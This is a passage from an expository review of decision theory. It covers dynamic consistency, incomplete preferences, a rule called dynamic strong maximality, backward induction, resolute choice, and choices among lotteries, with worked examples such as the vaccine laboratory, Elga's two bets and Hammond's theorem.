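Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later no longer wants to carry it out. Ekholm and Baker (2021), in *Multiple Beliefs, Dominance and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish two ways in which an agent's later choices can conflict with its plan:

- *Fallacious inconsistency*: a plan that was acceptable at the start becomes unacceptable later, so the agent has to abandon it.
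- *Fallible inconsistency*: the agent can keep to its plan, but a continuation that was unacceptable at the start has become acceptable too.

The example for both is a laboratory that has two months to develop a vaccine. It can work on one vaccine at a time, and after the first month it will learn which of two strains is causing an epidemic. Vaccine α targets one strain, β targets the other, and γ may work against both. Two virologists disagree about the probabilities, and the manager wants as many effective vaccines as possible.

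Suppose the manager ranks plans by the lower of the two virologists' expectations. The best plan is then to start with γ, switch to α if the strain α targets appears, and otherwise stay with γ. If the strain β targets appears, staying with γ gives an expected 0.65 effective vaccines on one virologist's probabilities and 0.80 on the other's, while switching to β gives 0.70 on both. The rule that recommended staying with γ now requires the manager to switch, which is fallacious inconsistency.

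Suppose instead that the manager rejects a plan only if another is at least as good on both virologists' probabilities and better on one. This leaves a preference gap wherever the virologists favour different plans, and it permits 7 of the 27 plans. One of these is to start with β and switch to α if α's strain appears. If that strain appears, switching gives an expected 0.80 and 0.50 effective vaccines on the two virologists' probabilities, and staying with β gives 0.40 and 0.55. Neither option is better on both, so the manager may stay with β.

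Every plan that included this continuation was unacceptable at the start. These plans gave at most 0.44 on the first virologist's probabilities and 0.685 on the second's. A better plan, which gave 0.695 and 0.78, was to start with γ, switch to α for its strain and otherwise stay with γ. That plan is no longer available once the laboratory has spent its first month on β. This is fallible inconsistency, with the same structure as in the souring tree, where five days at the beach become acceptable to Kay after she gives up six.

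Fallible inconsistency doesn't depend on chance, since it arises in the souring tree, which, unlike the laboratory's problem, has no chance event. Ekholm and Baker trace it to a plan that is dominated only by plans with a different first step. Taking the plan's first step rules out those other plans, which were all that made it unacceptable.

Proposition 2 rules out both failures. The agent loses no permissions, so it never has to abandon an acceptable plan, which rules out fallacious inconsistency. It also gains no permissions, so it can't end up with a continuation that it should have rejected at the start, which rules out fallible inconsistency. Plain maximality already prevents the fallacious kind when outcomes are certain, so Petersen needs clause (b) only for the fallible kind.

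Ekholm and Baker prove that the corresponding conditions on preferences are equivalent if the agent has a complete and transitive ranking. Such an agent always satisfies set expansion, so a plan it rejected can't become acceptable alongside the one it is following. They think this equivalence is why earlier writers had not separated the two kinds of inconsistency, and they regard the fallible kind as less serious. An agent that foresees fallacious inconsistency would pay a small sum to bind itself to its plan, but one that foresees fallible inconsistency would not, because nothing would make it abandon the plan.

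Petersen calls the property in Proposition 2 "strong dynamic consistency." Ekholm and Baker use "strong consistency" for a condition on preferences that Kay's don't meet, because they allow the drift in the souring tree. DSM leaves her preferences as they are and changes which choices they permit.

DSM does not meet a stricter standard, which Huntley calls subtree perfectness in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles* (2011). As *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) puts the idea, the best solution of a tree should not depend on any larger tree that contains it. But at the second node of the souring tree, DSM forbids a swap that it would permit if Kay's choices began there. Proposition 2 is compatible with this because it compares what DSM permits at different nodes of the same tree.

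### Planning backward

A sophisticated agent can predict its later choices accurately and still make choices that conflict with its earlier wishes. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) formulates sophistication as an axiom that can hold whether or not the agent is dynamically consistent. Backward induction gives no prediction at nodes where several options are permissible, so Petersen adopts the *splitting procedure*, which he credits to Rabinowicz's 1995 work. The agent splits the problem into one version for each option it could pick at such a node, and in each version it assumes that it will pick that option. It solves every version and then chooses among the solutions. In the souring tree, Kay considers one version in which she will take the course at the second node and another in which she will take five days. In the first she may keep her six days or set out for the course, and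 in the second she must keep her six days. She has no preference between six days and the course, so either is acceptable as her overall plan.

Petersen's Proposition 4 is that splitting does not guarantee opportunism if the agent uses plain strong maximality. He gives two reasons. First, strong maximality violates set expansion, as in the souring tree. Second, backward induction compares options locally, so an option that is eliminated at a late node is left out of comparisons at earlier nodes.

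Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Ann now or hold a second round between Bob and Carol. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, so she splits the problem. If Carol would win the second round, the teacher may choose either Ann or Carol. If Bob would win it, the teacher must choose Ann. The solutions are therefore Ann and Carol. The teacher has a gap between them, so she may hold the second round and plan to choose Carol. Strong maximality applied to all three students at once permits only Ann. The teacher misses this because Bob, the only reason for rejecting Carol, is not among the solutions she compares.

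This tree alone may not show a sure loss, because the teacher doesn't strictly prefer Ann to Carol. If she sticks to her plan unless she has what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation", she chooses Carol. If she is willing to break the second-round tie either way, she may choose Bob, whom she ranks below Ann.

The doubt disappears if the three students are Ann and two new students, Dev and Eva. The teacher uses the same rules as before.

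| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Dev | 70–79 | 65–75 |
| Eva | 75–85 | 50–64 |

Ann is clearly better than Dev at maths, and they are level in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Dev. Dev is clearly better than Eva at English, and they are level in maths, so the teacher ranks Dev above Eva. Ann's and Eva's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. These preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle and are therefore Suzumura consistent.

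Now the teacher can give the prize to Eva at once or hold a second round between Ann and Dev. She predicts correctly that she would choose Ann in the second round, so at the first node she compares Eva with Ann, finds a gap, and may give the prize to Eva. If she does, she passes up a sure gain, because she strictly prefers Dev to Eva and could have chosen Dev. Strong maximality over all three students would have ruled out Dev because of Ann, and Eva because of Dev.

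Ordinary maximality fails in the same way here, in line with the general result in *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*. Whether one can safely solve a problem by working backward from the end depends on the choice rule. Huntley and Troffaes give necessary and sufficient conditions on the rule for problems without chance that unfold in discrete steps.

### How DSM repairs backward induction

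By Proposition 5, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences reaches a strongly maximal end point if it uses backward induction with splitting and applies DSM at each node.

The repair works only if the agent compares each plan with every plan in the tree. Backward induction shows the teacher that she would never choose Dev in the second round. If she then applied DSM only to Ann and Eva, clause (a) would permit both. Clause (b) would rule out neither, because it depends on earlier nodes and the first node has none. Proposition 5 would then be false. But clause (a) requires a plan to be strongly maximal among all the plans available at the node, including Dev, so it rules out Eva.

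On this reading, the proof reuses the argument that the agent loses no permissions. At least one plan is strongly maximal at the first node, because the preferences are Suzumura consistent. Any such plan stays strongly maximal at every node it passes through, and clause (b) never excludes it. Backward induction therefore yields the prediction, at each of those nodes, that the agent might follow the plan, and splitting produces a version of the problem in which the agent does. At the first node the agent applies clause (a) to the full set of plans, so it picks a strongly maximal one. By Proposition 2, it then never gains permission to switch to a plan that was not strongly maximal at the start.

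One can question whether the teacher was wrong to choose Eva. She would always have chosen Ann over Dev, so Dev was arguably never a real possibility. Petersen's standard counts any plan in the tree, including plans the agent knows it would not carry out. A critic who counted only plans that survive backward induction would not count this example as a missed gain, and would have less reason to want the repair.

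This dispute does not arise if preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some plan to p. Because the tree is finite, the agent also strictly prefers some undominated plan to p. That undominated plan survives backward induction, so the agent rules out p when comparing the solutions. An agent with transitive preferences can therefore use ordinary maximality with splitting and choose only undominated plans at the first node.

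So Kay can plan well without DSM, but she needs it at the later nodes if she doesn't hold to her plan. Once she has set out for the painting course, plain maximality lets her swap it for five days at the beach. The splitting procedure protects her only if she keeps to her earlier plan whenever she has no strict preference for something else. With DSM, she can forget which plan she had in mind, but she has to remember which plans were permissible before.

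### Resolute choice

A resolute agent needs no tie-breaker. It picks a strongly maximal plan at the first node and carries it out, so it ends at a strongly maximal end point. Petersen omits a formal derivation because the result holds by construction, since the agent never carries out a plan that was unacceptable from an earlier point of view. He adds that an informal version of resoluteness often appears in discussions of AI alignment under the name "updatelessness".

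The agent's preferences must still be Suzumura consistent, because otherwise there may be no plan that the agent can rationally choose and then stick to. Rabinowicz calls a cycle of preferences vicious if none of the options in it is worth choosing. Under strong maximality, every cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids is vicious. Rabinowicz allows that resoluteness can save an agent with a benign cycle, where a rational choice is still possible, but thinks that a vicious cycle is a much more serious problem.

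When outcomes are certain and preferences are stable, an agent can resolutely follow a strongly maximal plan without ever acting against its present preferences. By the first half of Proposition 2, the plan remains strongly maximal to the end, so there is no node at which the agent strictly prefers another available plan. The usual objection to resoluteness, that it can require acting against such preferences, therefore does not apply. If Kay has set out for the painting course, for example, resoluteness only requires her to refuse a swap she does not prefer to make.

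Kay still has to refuse it, and Rabinowicz denies that rationality requires her to. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he suggests that rationality, as a requirement on actions, is local and not global. On that view, whether Kay's choice at the second node is rational depends on what she faces there, and her earlier plan does not make it irrational to take the five days.

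## Plans that run through chance events

When a decision tree contains chance nodes, an agent cannot compare plans just by comparing end points. One plan might take Kay to the beach if a coin lands heads and to the painting course if it lands tails. To apply DSM to such plans, she has to rank lotteries, including lotteries over outcomes between which she has a gap. DSM uses whatever ranking she has, so that ranking determines which plans are dominated and therefore which ones the rule forbids.

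### Ranking lotteries with a set of functions

An agent with complete preferences can rank lotteries using one probability function P and one desirability function V. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. The desirability of a lottery is the average desirability of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For incomplete preferences, Petersen uses a theorem from Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), which replaces the single pair with a set of pairs ⟨P, V⟩. Each pair is one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences without contradicting the preferences it already has.

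The agent weakly prefers one prospect to another if every pair in the set ranks them that way:

X ≿ Y if and only if V(X) ≥ V(Y) for every ⟨P, V⟩ in the set.

This formula and those below are reconstructed from verbal statements. The preference is strict if X is also more desirable than Y on at least one pair. If X is more desirable on some pairs and Y is more desirable on others, the agent has a gap between them.

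The theorem holds only if the agent has preferences over a rich domain of propositions, in which any proposition that is not impossible can be divided further. A short list of holidays is not enough. The agent must also not be indifferent between everything, and its preferences must have a completion that is continuous and impartial. Continuity means that the ranking does not jump at the limit of a sequence of prospects. Impartiality means that if two equally good propositions remain equally good when each is combined with the same better or worse alternative, they do so with every such alternative. The reason is that they remain equally good only if they are equally probable.

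Petersen assumes precise beliefs, so all pairs have the same P. His agent assigns a single probability to the coin landing heads, even if it has no settled way of weighing the beach against painting.

Suppose each function in Kay's set gives a beach holiday one point per day and gives the painting course b points, where b can be any number from 3 to 9. She has a gap between the course and any holiday of four to seven days. A coin toss between seven days and the course is worth (7 + b)/2, which ranges from 5 to 8, so she also has a gap between the toss and six days. She prefers the toss to four days, even though she has a gap between the course and four days, because every function gives the toss at least 5 points.

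Preferences that fit the formula are transitive. If every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. So the formula can't represent the teacher in Bradley's example, who ranked Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol but did not rank Ann against Carol. For agents the formula does represent, strong maximality permits the same options as ordinary maximality.

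### Three assumptions

Petersen's results for trees with chance nodes use up to three assumptions. Here n is a chance node, m is any node that may come next, and p(m) is the part of plan p from m onward.

**Material Planning** gives the value of a plan at a chance node as the probability-weighted average of the values of its continuations:

V(p) = Σₘ P(m | p) · V(m ∧ p(m)).

Here P(m | p) is the probability of reaching m if the agent follows p. When preferences are incomplete, the agent computes this sum for every V in its set, and it weakly prefers one plan to another if every V assigns the first at least as high a value as the second.

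The name comes from logic. A plan is a set of statements such as "if heads, go to the beach; if tails, take the course." If each is a material conditional, which is false only when its condition holds and its consequence does not, then the statements are all true exactly when one of the plan's possible results comes about. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) point out this equivalence in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*. On this reading, learning that a plan will be carried out can be evidence about how the chance event will turn out, which is why the formula contains P(m | p) instead of P(m).

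**Preference Stability** requires the agent to rank two continuations the same way before and after it reaches the node where they begin:

p(m) ≿ₙ q(m) if and only if p(m) ≿ₘ q(m).

The subscript shows the node from which the agent compares them. The assumption has to concern continuations, not whole plans, because a plan can be better overall but worse after tails. An agent that updates in the standard way satisfies this assumption. Under the updating rule that Huttegger and Rothfus use, learning m changes the desirability of everything the agent can still do by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

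**Plan-Independent Probabilities** requires that the chance event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards:

P(m | p) = P(m | q) for all plans p and q available at n.

A coin toss satisfies this. An event that depends on someone's prediction of the agent's later choice may not.

### Replanning after a chance event

Proposition 3 extends the result for naive choice under certainty. Given all three assumptions, an agent that replans with DSM at every node neither loses nor gains permissions as it moves through the tree.

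This claim needs careful wording when there are chance nodes, because a permissible continuation can then belong to an impermissible plan. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two travel agents serves Kay, and each offers her six days or seven. The plan "seven if heads, six if tails" gives her seven days after heads, which is permissible, but she should reject the plan at the outset because "seven either way" is better. DSM provably permits a continuation at m if and only if it belongs to at least one plan that DSM permitted at n. Clause (b) must likewise count a continuation as permissible earlier if some strongly maximal plan contained it.

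The main step of the proof is a substitution. Suppose p is strongly maximal at n, but at m the agent strictly prefers another continuation z to p(m). Let p* be the plan that replaces p(m) with z and otherwise matches p. Because the probabilities don't depend on the plan, everything else cancels:

V(p*) − V(p) = P(m) · [V(z) − V(p(m))].

If m has positive probability, this difference is never negative and is positive for at least one V. The agent therefore preferred p* to p at n, which contradicts the assumption that p was strongly maximal. So every continuation of a permissible plan stays strongly maximal, and clause (b) does not exclude it. Huttegger and Rothfus use the same kind of substitution in a proof about agents with complete preferences.

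Clause (b) keeps the agent from gaining permissions. When the agent reaches m, at least one continuation belongs to a plan that was permissible at n, and by the substitution argument this continuation still passes clause (a). Clause (b) therefore excludes every continuation that was not part of any plan permissible at n.

Clause (b) matters in Ekholm and Baker's vaccine laboratory example. If the manager starts with vaccine β and the strain that α targets then appears, staying with β passes clause (a), but no plan that was acceptable at the start included staying with β in that event. DSM therefore forbids it, because switching to α did belong to an acceptable plan. The preference gaps in this example come from two virologists who assign different probabilities, so the case falls outside Petersen's restriction to precise beliefs. The substitution argument still works, because one can compute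 the difference separately with each virologist's probability of reaching m.

Huttegger and Rothfus require less. They define a dynamically consistent agent as one that continues to accept a plan it accepted at the start, though it may also come to accept a continuation it once rejected. They chose this one-way condition partly because the two-way version seems to conflict with the view that preference gaps are permissible. Their example has the same structure as the souring tree. They think rationality should make it possible to avoid suboptimal plans but need not guarantee that an agent avoids them. DSM meets the two-way condition, at least for continuations, by making permissibility depend on the past.

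### When the odds depend on the plan

Sequential Transparent Newcomb, a problem that Petersen credits to Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, violates Plan-Independent Probabilities. In a simple version, a psychologist puts $1,000 in a small glass box. She puts $10,000 in a large glass box if she predicts that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. Otherwise she leaves the large box empty. Her predictions are right nine times out of ten. The agent then sees both boxes and takes either the large one or both.

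Suppose the agent cares only about money, so it takes the small box if the large one is empty. It therefore has to choose between two plans for when the large box is full.

| Plan | Chance that the large box is full | Result if full | Result if empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | 90% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,100 |
| Take both boxes | 10% | $11,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

At the start, the plan to leave the small box is better by $7,100. Once the agent sees a full box, taking both pays $1,000 more. Taking both is at least as good after either chance event, but it is the worse plan overall. The substitution step fails because changing the continuation at one node also changes the probability of reaching that node.

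An agent that replans at every node therefore abandons the plan it accepted at the start. The agent in the example has complete preferences, so preferential gaps don't cause this. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* accordingly attributes the restriction in Proposition 3 to naive choice, in which the agent considers only what lies ahead.

Proposition 6 drops Plan-Independent Probabilities. It states that an agent that plans backward with DSM is dynamically consistent in the two-way sense, given only Material Planning and Preference Stability. The proof doesn't need the substitution step, because backward induction builds every plan out of continuations that the agent would accept when it got there. One can reconstruct the argument in two passes:

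1. Start at the end of the tree and work back to the first node. At each node, keep the continuations that are strongly maximal among those the agent could still carry out. Where several remain, use the splitting procedure and consider each in turn.
2. Go forward from the first node and apply clause (b), which removes any continuation that belonged to no plan permitted earlier.

A plan that the agent accepts at the start can't later become unacceptable, because the first pass used only continuations that were acceptable at their own nodes. A continuation that the agent rejected at the start can't later become acceptable, because the second pass removes it. Removing it doesn't change which plans are best, because some undominated plan beats it.

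In this argument, clause (a) compares only feasible plans, meaning those the agent would carry out. If it compared all plans in the tree, the agent with the glass boxes would reject taking both because leaving the small box is better, and would reject leaving the small box because it would not follow through, so no plan would remain. The result for certain outcomes and intransitive preferences, however, needed clause (a) to compare every plan. Both versions permit the same plans when outcomes are certain and preferences are transitive, but for other agents Petersen's two results seem to need different versions of the clause.

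Proposition 6 also offers limited protection. The agent with the glass boxes predicts that it would take both, so its only feasible plan is to do so, and it gets an average of $2,000, even though another plan in the tree was worth $9,100 by its own standards at the start. Petersen claims only that incomplete preferences don't make the agent any less opportunistic in such cases. It does as well as an agent with complete preferences that plans in the same way.

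A resolute agent gets $9,100 on average by leaving the small box. But when the large box is full, it has to leave $1,000 that it would now prefer to take, a conflict that never arises when outcomes are certain.

If the psychologist never makes a mistake, each plan leads to a known sum. Petersen nevertheless excludes this case from the results for certain outcomes, because the agent still learns something along the way that depends on its later choice. Proposition 6 covers this case.

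Huttegger and Rothfus remove the inconsistency by changing how the agent values plans. Rothfus had argued in an earlier paper, *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020), that an agent that maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent if the statements that make up a plan are material conditionals. He and Huttegger suggest reading the statements instead as indicative conditionals, which concern what to do if the agent in fact finds the large box full. Such conditionals satisfy two conditions that Bradley proposed:

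- *Additivity*: the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its conditionals.
- *The Indicative Property*: the agent ranks "if α, then β" at least as high as "if α, then γ" exactly when it ranks α-and-β at least as high as α-and-γ.

Under these conditions, a plan that is best at the start provably remains best. In the example, if the box is full, taking both is worth $11,000 and leaving the small one is worth $10,000, so the agent prefers from the start to plan on taking both. The agent is consistent but still averages only $2,000.

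### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) gives a well-known argument against agents whose beliefs don't fix exact probabilities. Suppose Kay's evidence supports any probability from 10% to 80% that it will rain on a particular day next year. A bookmaker offers her two bets, one right after the other, and she knows from the start that she will be offered both.

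- The *bet against rain* costs her $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it stays dry.
- The *bet on rain* pays her $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry.

If the probability of rain is p, the bet against rain is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the bet on rain is worth 25p − 10 dollars. Kay has a gap between taking each bet and not betting, so she may refuse either bet when it is considered separately. But if she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather.

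| Plan | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average at 10% | Average at 80% | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| Take only the bet against rain | −10 | +15 | +12.5 | −5 | Yes |
| Take only the bet on rain | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | +10 | Yes |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No: taking both is better |

Elga holds that a rational agent would not refuse both bets and concludes that its probabilities should be sharp. If an agent assigns rain a sharp probability p, the bet against rain is favourable when p is below 60%, and the bet on rain when p is above 40%. At least one bet is therefore always favourable, so the agent never strictly prefers refusing both.

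DSM gives the same protection without making Kay's probability sharp. If she refuses the bet against rain, she then has a gap between the bet on rain and nothing, so both options meet clause (a). Clause (b) requires her to accept the bet on rain, because taking only that bet was permissible at the start and refusing both was not. If she takes the bet against rain instead, she may accept or refuse the bet on rain, because taking both bets and taking only the first were both permissible from the start.

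Petersen's formal results don't strictly cover this case, because Kay's preference gaps come from her beliefs, not from how she values money. Bradley's full representation does cover it, since the pairs in the set can differ in their probability function P. All the chance events in this tree come after her last choice, so each plan leads to a fixed lottery and she only has to compare four lotteries. The argument from the souring tree then applies unchanged.

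Kay could instead pick one probability from her range and use it for every bet, which would also stop her from refusing both. But she would then behave exactly like someone with a sharp probability, which removes much of the reason for having a range. Under DSM, taking only the bet against rain today would not commit Kay to betting as though rain were unlikely in a later, unrelated series of offers.

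### Opaque sweetening

In Elga's case, taking both bets beats refusing both whatever the weather, so it is hard to deny that refusing both is worse. It is less clear what an agent should prefer when one lottery seems better overall but not in any particular state. Philosophers call these cases opaque sweetening, and Caspar Hare made them prominent in *Take the Sugar* (2010).

Suppose B+ is the painting course plus a free set of paints, which adds half a point on every function. Kay can choose between two lotteries on the same coin toss.

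| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | Seven days at the beach (A+) | Course with paints (B+) | 3.75 + b/2 |
| Plain | Course (B) | Six days at the beach (A) | 3 + b/2 |

The sweetened lottery is worth three quarters of a point more whatever the value of b, so Kay strictly prefers it under Bradley's representation. Yet if the coin lands heads, she has a gap between seven days and the course, and if it lands tails, she has a gap between the course with paints and six days. She therefore knows in advance that, whichever way the coin lands, she will not prefer the sweetened lottery's prize to the plain one's.

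Two principles conflict here. *Stochastic Dominance* favours one lottery over another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The sweetened lottery meets this condition. Both lotteries give Kay a 50% chance of something at least as good as six days, and a 50% chance of something at least as good as the plain course. Only the sweetened one gives her any chance of something at least as good as seven days, or as the course with paints. *Statewise Maximality* permits a lottery if there is no state in which the agent prefers the outcome of an alternative. It therefore permits the plain lottery.

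Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality. According to the Argument from Full Information, Kay would have no preference if she knew whether the coin had landed heads or tails, so it seems odd to criticise her for lacking one now. According to the Argument from the Primacy of Final Outcomes, she will end up with a holiday or a course, not with a lottery, and the plain lottery never gives her something worse than the sweetened one would have. One reply to the first argument is that a fully informed Kay would have no objection to the sweetened lottery either, so her lack of a preference doesn't give her a reason to ignore the chances while she is uninformed.

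Their own argument for Stochastic Dominance in these cases uses three premises: transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, and the claim that an agent may reason from the chances alone, at least when its choice involves no gaps. The Sure-Thing Principle requires the agent to ignore states in which two lotteries have the same outcome, and to prefer a lottery that is better in every state.

An argument from these premises uses a third outcome, O, which is a single afternoon at the beach. Kay likes O less than either six days or the course. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn is equally likely to be red, white or blue.

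| Lottery | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | O |
| 2 | O | B | A |
| 3 | B | O | A |
| 4 | B | A | O |

Lotteries 1 and 2 differ only on red and blue, where they offer the same even chance of A and O. Kay has no gap between A and O, so she can reason from the chances and be indifferent between the two lotteries. Going from 2 to 3 swaps O and B in the same way, and going from 3 to 4 swaps O and A. By transitivity, she is indifferent between lotteries 1 and 4. These have the same outcome on blue, so by the Sure-Thing Principle she is also indifferent between "A if red, B if white" and "B if red, A if white".

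An even chance between red and white works like a coin toss, so Kay is indifferent between the plain lottery and its mirror image, which gives A on heads and B on tails. The sweetened lottery gives a better outcome than the mirror image on both heads and tails, so she prefers it to the mirror image and, by transitivity, to the plain lottery.

A defender of Statewise Maximality has to reject at least one premise. Transitivity is an obvious choice for anyone who accepts Bradley's weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which would allow Kay to leave lotteries 1 and 4 unranked even though a chain of indifference connects them. But the defender cannot reject transitivity for an agent that ranks lotteries with a set of functions, because such a ranking is always transitive.

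### How the ranking of lotteries changes what DSM forbids

Suppose Kay can take the sweetened lottery now or move on to a choice between the plain lottery and the painting course for certain. Given the set of functions, she has a gap between the course and each lottery, but she prefers the sweetened lottery to the plain one. So at the start, the plain lottery is impermissible and the course is permissible. If she moves on, clause (b) requires her to take the course.

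If she follows Statewise Maximality instead, the plain lottery is permissible from the start. Clause (b) doesn't exclude it at the second node, so she may take it. The tree and the choice rule are the same in both cases. Petersen's framework matches Stochastic Dominance because it computes an expected value with every function.

Ranking with functions also goes further than Stochastic Dominance. Suppose Kay's set contains just two functions, one favouring time with her children and one favouring painting, and she is offered a trip that combines a little of each.

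| Option | Family function | Painting function |
|---|---|---|
| Beach holiday | 10 | 0 |
| Painting course | 0 | 10 |
| Combined trip | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the holiday and the course | 5 | 5 |

Kay has a gap between the combined trip and the holiday, and between the combined trip and the course. But both functions rank the coin toss above the combined trip, so she prefers the toss, and DSM forbids the combined trip when the toss is available. This preference does not follow from Stochastic Dominance, because she ranks neither outcome of the toss at least as high as the combined trip.

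The preference violates Negative Dominance, a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses. The principle says that an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Someone who accepts it has to rank lotteries differently, and would then let Kay take the combined trip. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a puzzle about agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several dimensions of an outcome. In response, he develops a new theory of choice under uncertainty and asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

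Opaque sweetening can also result from Kay's own choices. Suppose the coin toss comes first. After heads she chooses between seven days and the course, and after tails she chooses between the course with paints and six days. Before the toss, the plan "course if heads, six days if tails" is impermissible on the set of functions, because it gives her the plain lottery when she could have the sweetened one.

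DSM nevertheless lets her take the course after heads, because that choice is also part of the permissible plan "course if heads, course with paints if tails". It lets her take six days after tails, because that choice is also part of the permissible plan "seven days if heads, six days if tails". If she would make both choices, she is following a dominated plan without breaking the rule at either node. The two-way consistency in Proposition 3 holds for each continuation, but it doesn't guarantee that the choices she would make after different chance events form a permissible plan. To rule this out, clause (b) would also have to depend on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

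## The objection that choices should not depend on past options

Kay has swapped her six days at the beach (A) for the painting course (B), and a travel agent now offers her five days (A−) for the course. Her neighbour Ravi has the same preferences and a place on the course, but nobody ever offered him six days. The travel agent makes him the same offer, and neither will get further offers. DSM lets Ravi take either option but requires Kay to keep the course, because five days were impermissible for her when she could still have had six.

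Dynamic strong maximality breaks Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson's forcing pump assumes this principle. Seamus Bradley states the idea more bluntly: "Your past decisions are irrelevant to rational choice." He takes his name for the principle from McClennen, who rejects it, and notes that Lara Buchak calls the same idea "Only Future".

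### The argument, premise by premise

The case against DSM runs as follows:

1. Kay and Ravi have the same preferences and the same options.
2. What an agent may rationally choose depends only on its preferences and on what it can still reach.
3. So Kay and Ravi may rationally choose the same things.
4. Ravi may take the five days, since he doesn't prefer the course to them.
5. So Kay may take the five days too, and a rule that forbids this is wrong about what is rational.

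A defender of DSM could deny premise 1 by treating "five days" and "five days after turning down six" as different outcomes. Kay could then prefer the course to "five days after turning down six" without violating Separability. Seamus Bradley rejects this move using Broome's principle that two outcomes count as different only if the difference could justify a preference between them. These two differ only in their history, which can't justify a preference if Separability is true. Another problem is that if any difference in history can create a new outcome, no pattern of choices could violate Separability.

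DSM allows Ravi to take the five days, so it accepts premise 4 and has to reject premise 2. Premise 2 has two main motivations. Elga, arguing against planning as a solution to sequential puzzles, thinks it is a defect in a theory if rational requirements can change while the agent's current preferences stay the same. Brian Hedden defends "time-slice rationality", the view that every principle of rationality concerns a single moment, because he thinks what it is rational to do should depend on one's current mental state.

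Hedden's reason counts less clearly against DSM than it may seem to, because Kay's memory of turning down six days is part of her current mental state. A duplicate of Kay with a false memory of turning down six days would also keep the course if she applied DSM. One could still object that such a memory shouldn't matter, but defending that claim requires Separability itself.

### Hammond's theorem

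Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* uses a condition much like Separability to derive a complete ranking from an agent's behaviour. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* takes its formal decision trees from the same paper. In outline, suppose that an agent has at least one permissible option at every choice node of every finite tree, and that its behaviour meets two conditions:

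- *Consistency*: at any node, the agent may choose exactly what it could choose if the tree began there.
- *Consequentialism*: which outcomes the agent may end up with depends only on which outcomes are available, and not on how the tree arranges them.

The agent must then behave as though it ranked all outcomes completely and transitively. A short argument for trees without chance nodes shows why. Write C(S) for the outcomes that the agent may end up with when the set S is available. Take a smaller set T within S that includes at least one member of C(S). Build a tree in which the agent either takes an outcome outside T at once or moves on to a choice among the members of T. The agent may move on, because by consequentialism it may end up with some outcome in T. Once it has done so, consistency allows it exactly the outcomes in C(T). Therefore:

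C(T) = C(S) ∩ T.

Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent may choose X when only X and Y are available. This ranking is complete because the agent may choose at least one of any two outcomes. It is also transitive. Suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, and that all three outcomes are available. At least one of them is permissible. If Z is permissible, then so is Y, by the equation applied to Y and Z. If Y is permissible, then so is X, by the equation applied to X and Y. So X is permissible in every case, and the equation applied to X and Z gives X ≿ Z.

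Kay's choices violate the equation under DSM. She may end up with A or B when A, B and A− are available, so the equation would allow only B from the pair B and A−. But someone who starts with that pair, as Ravi does, may take either.

DSM satisfies consequentialism when outcomes are certain. By the corollary to Petersen's Proposition 2, an agent that replans with DSM may reach exactly the strongly maximal outcomes, however the tree arranges them. DSM therefore violates consistency. An agent that replans with ordinary maximality satisfies consistency, so it treats Kay and Ravi alike, but it violates consequentialism. The outcomes it may reach depend on the shape of the tree, which is how it can lose a day in the souring tree. An agent whose permissions reflect a preference gap must violate one of the two conditions, and only violating consistency protects it from dominated outcomes.

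If trees may contain chance nodes, Hammond's conditions also imply the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better. In a later version of the result, Hammond starts from an agent's preferences and asks when some rule of behaviour, defined for all trees, can avoid regrettable consequences under all predictable circumstances. Again, this is possible only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Since Kay can avoid dominated outcomes with incomplete preferences when outcomes are certain, avoiding regret throughout Hammond's trees must be a stronger requirement.

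### Choice rules in a subtree and in the whole tree

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, make a similar distinction for rules that compare whole plans. In their systems, a person chooses a path, and each step adds an uncertain reward whose size she learns only at the end. A choice rule selects the acceptable paths at the start. Huntley and Troffaes compare this selection with the one the same rule would make if she started at a later node.

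The *principle of optimality*, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, requires that whatever is acceptable from the start is still acceptable when one solves the rest of the tree by itself. *Subtree perfectness* also requires that nothing else is acceptable in that part of the tree. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule is subtree perfect if and only if the equation above holds and adding the same reward to every option never changes which options are acceptable. The equation holds exactly when the rule amounts to a complete and transitive ranking.

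They checked four rules for agents that have a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

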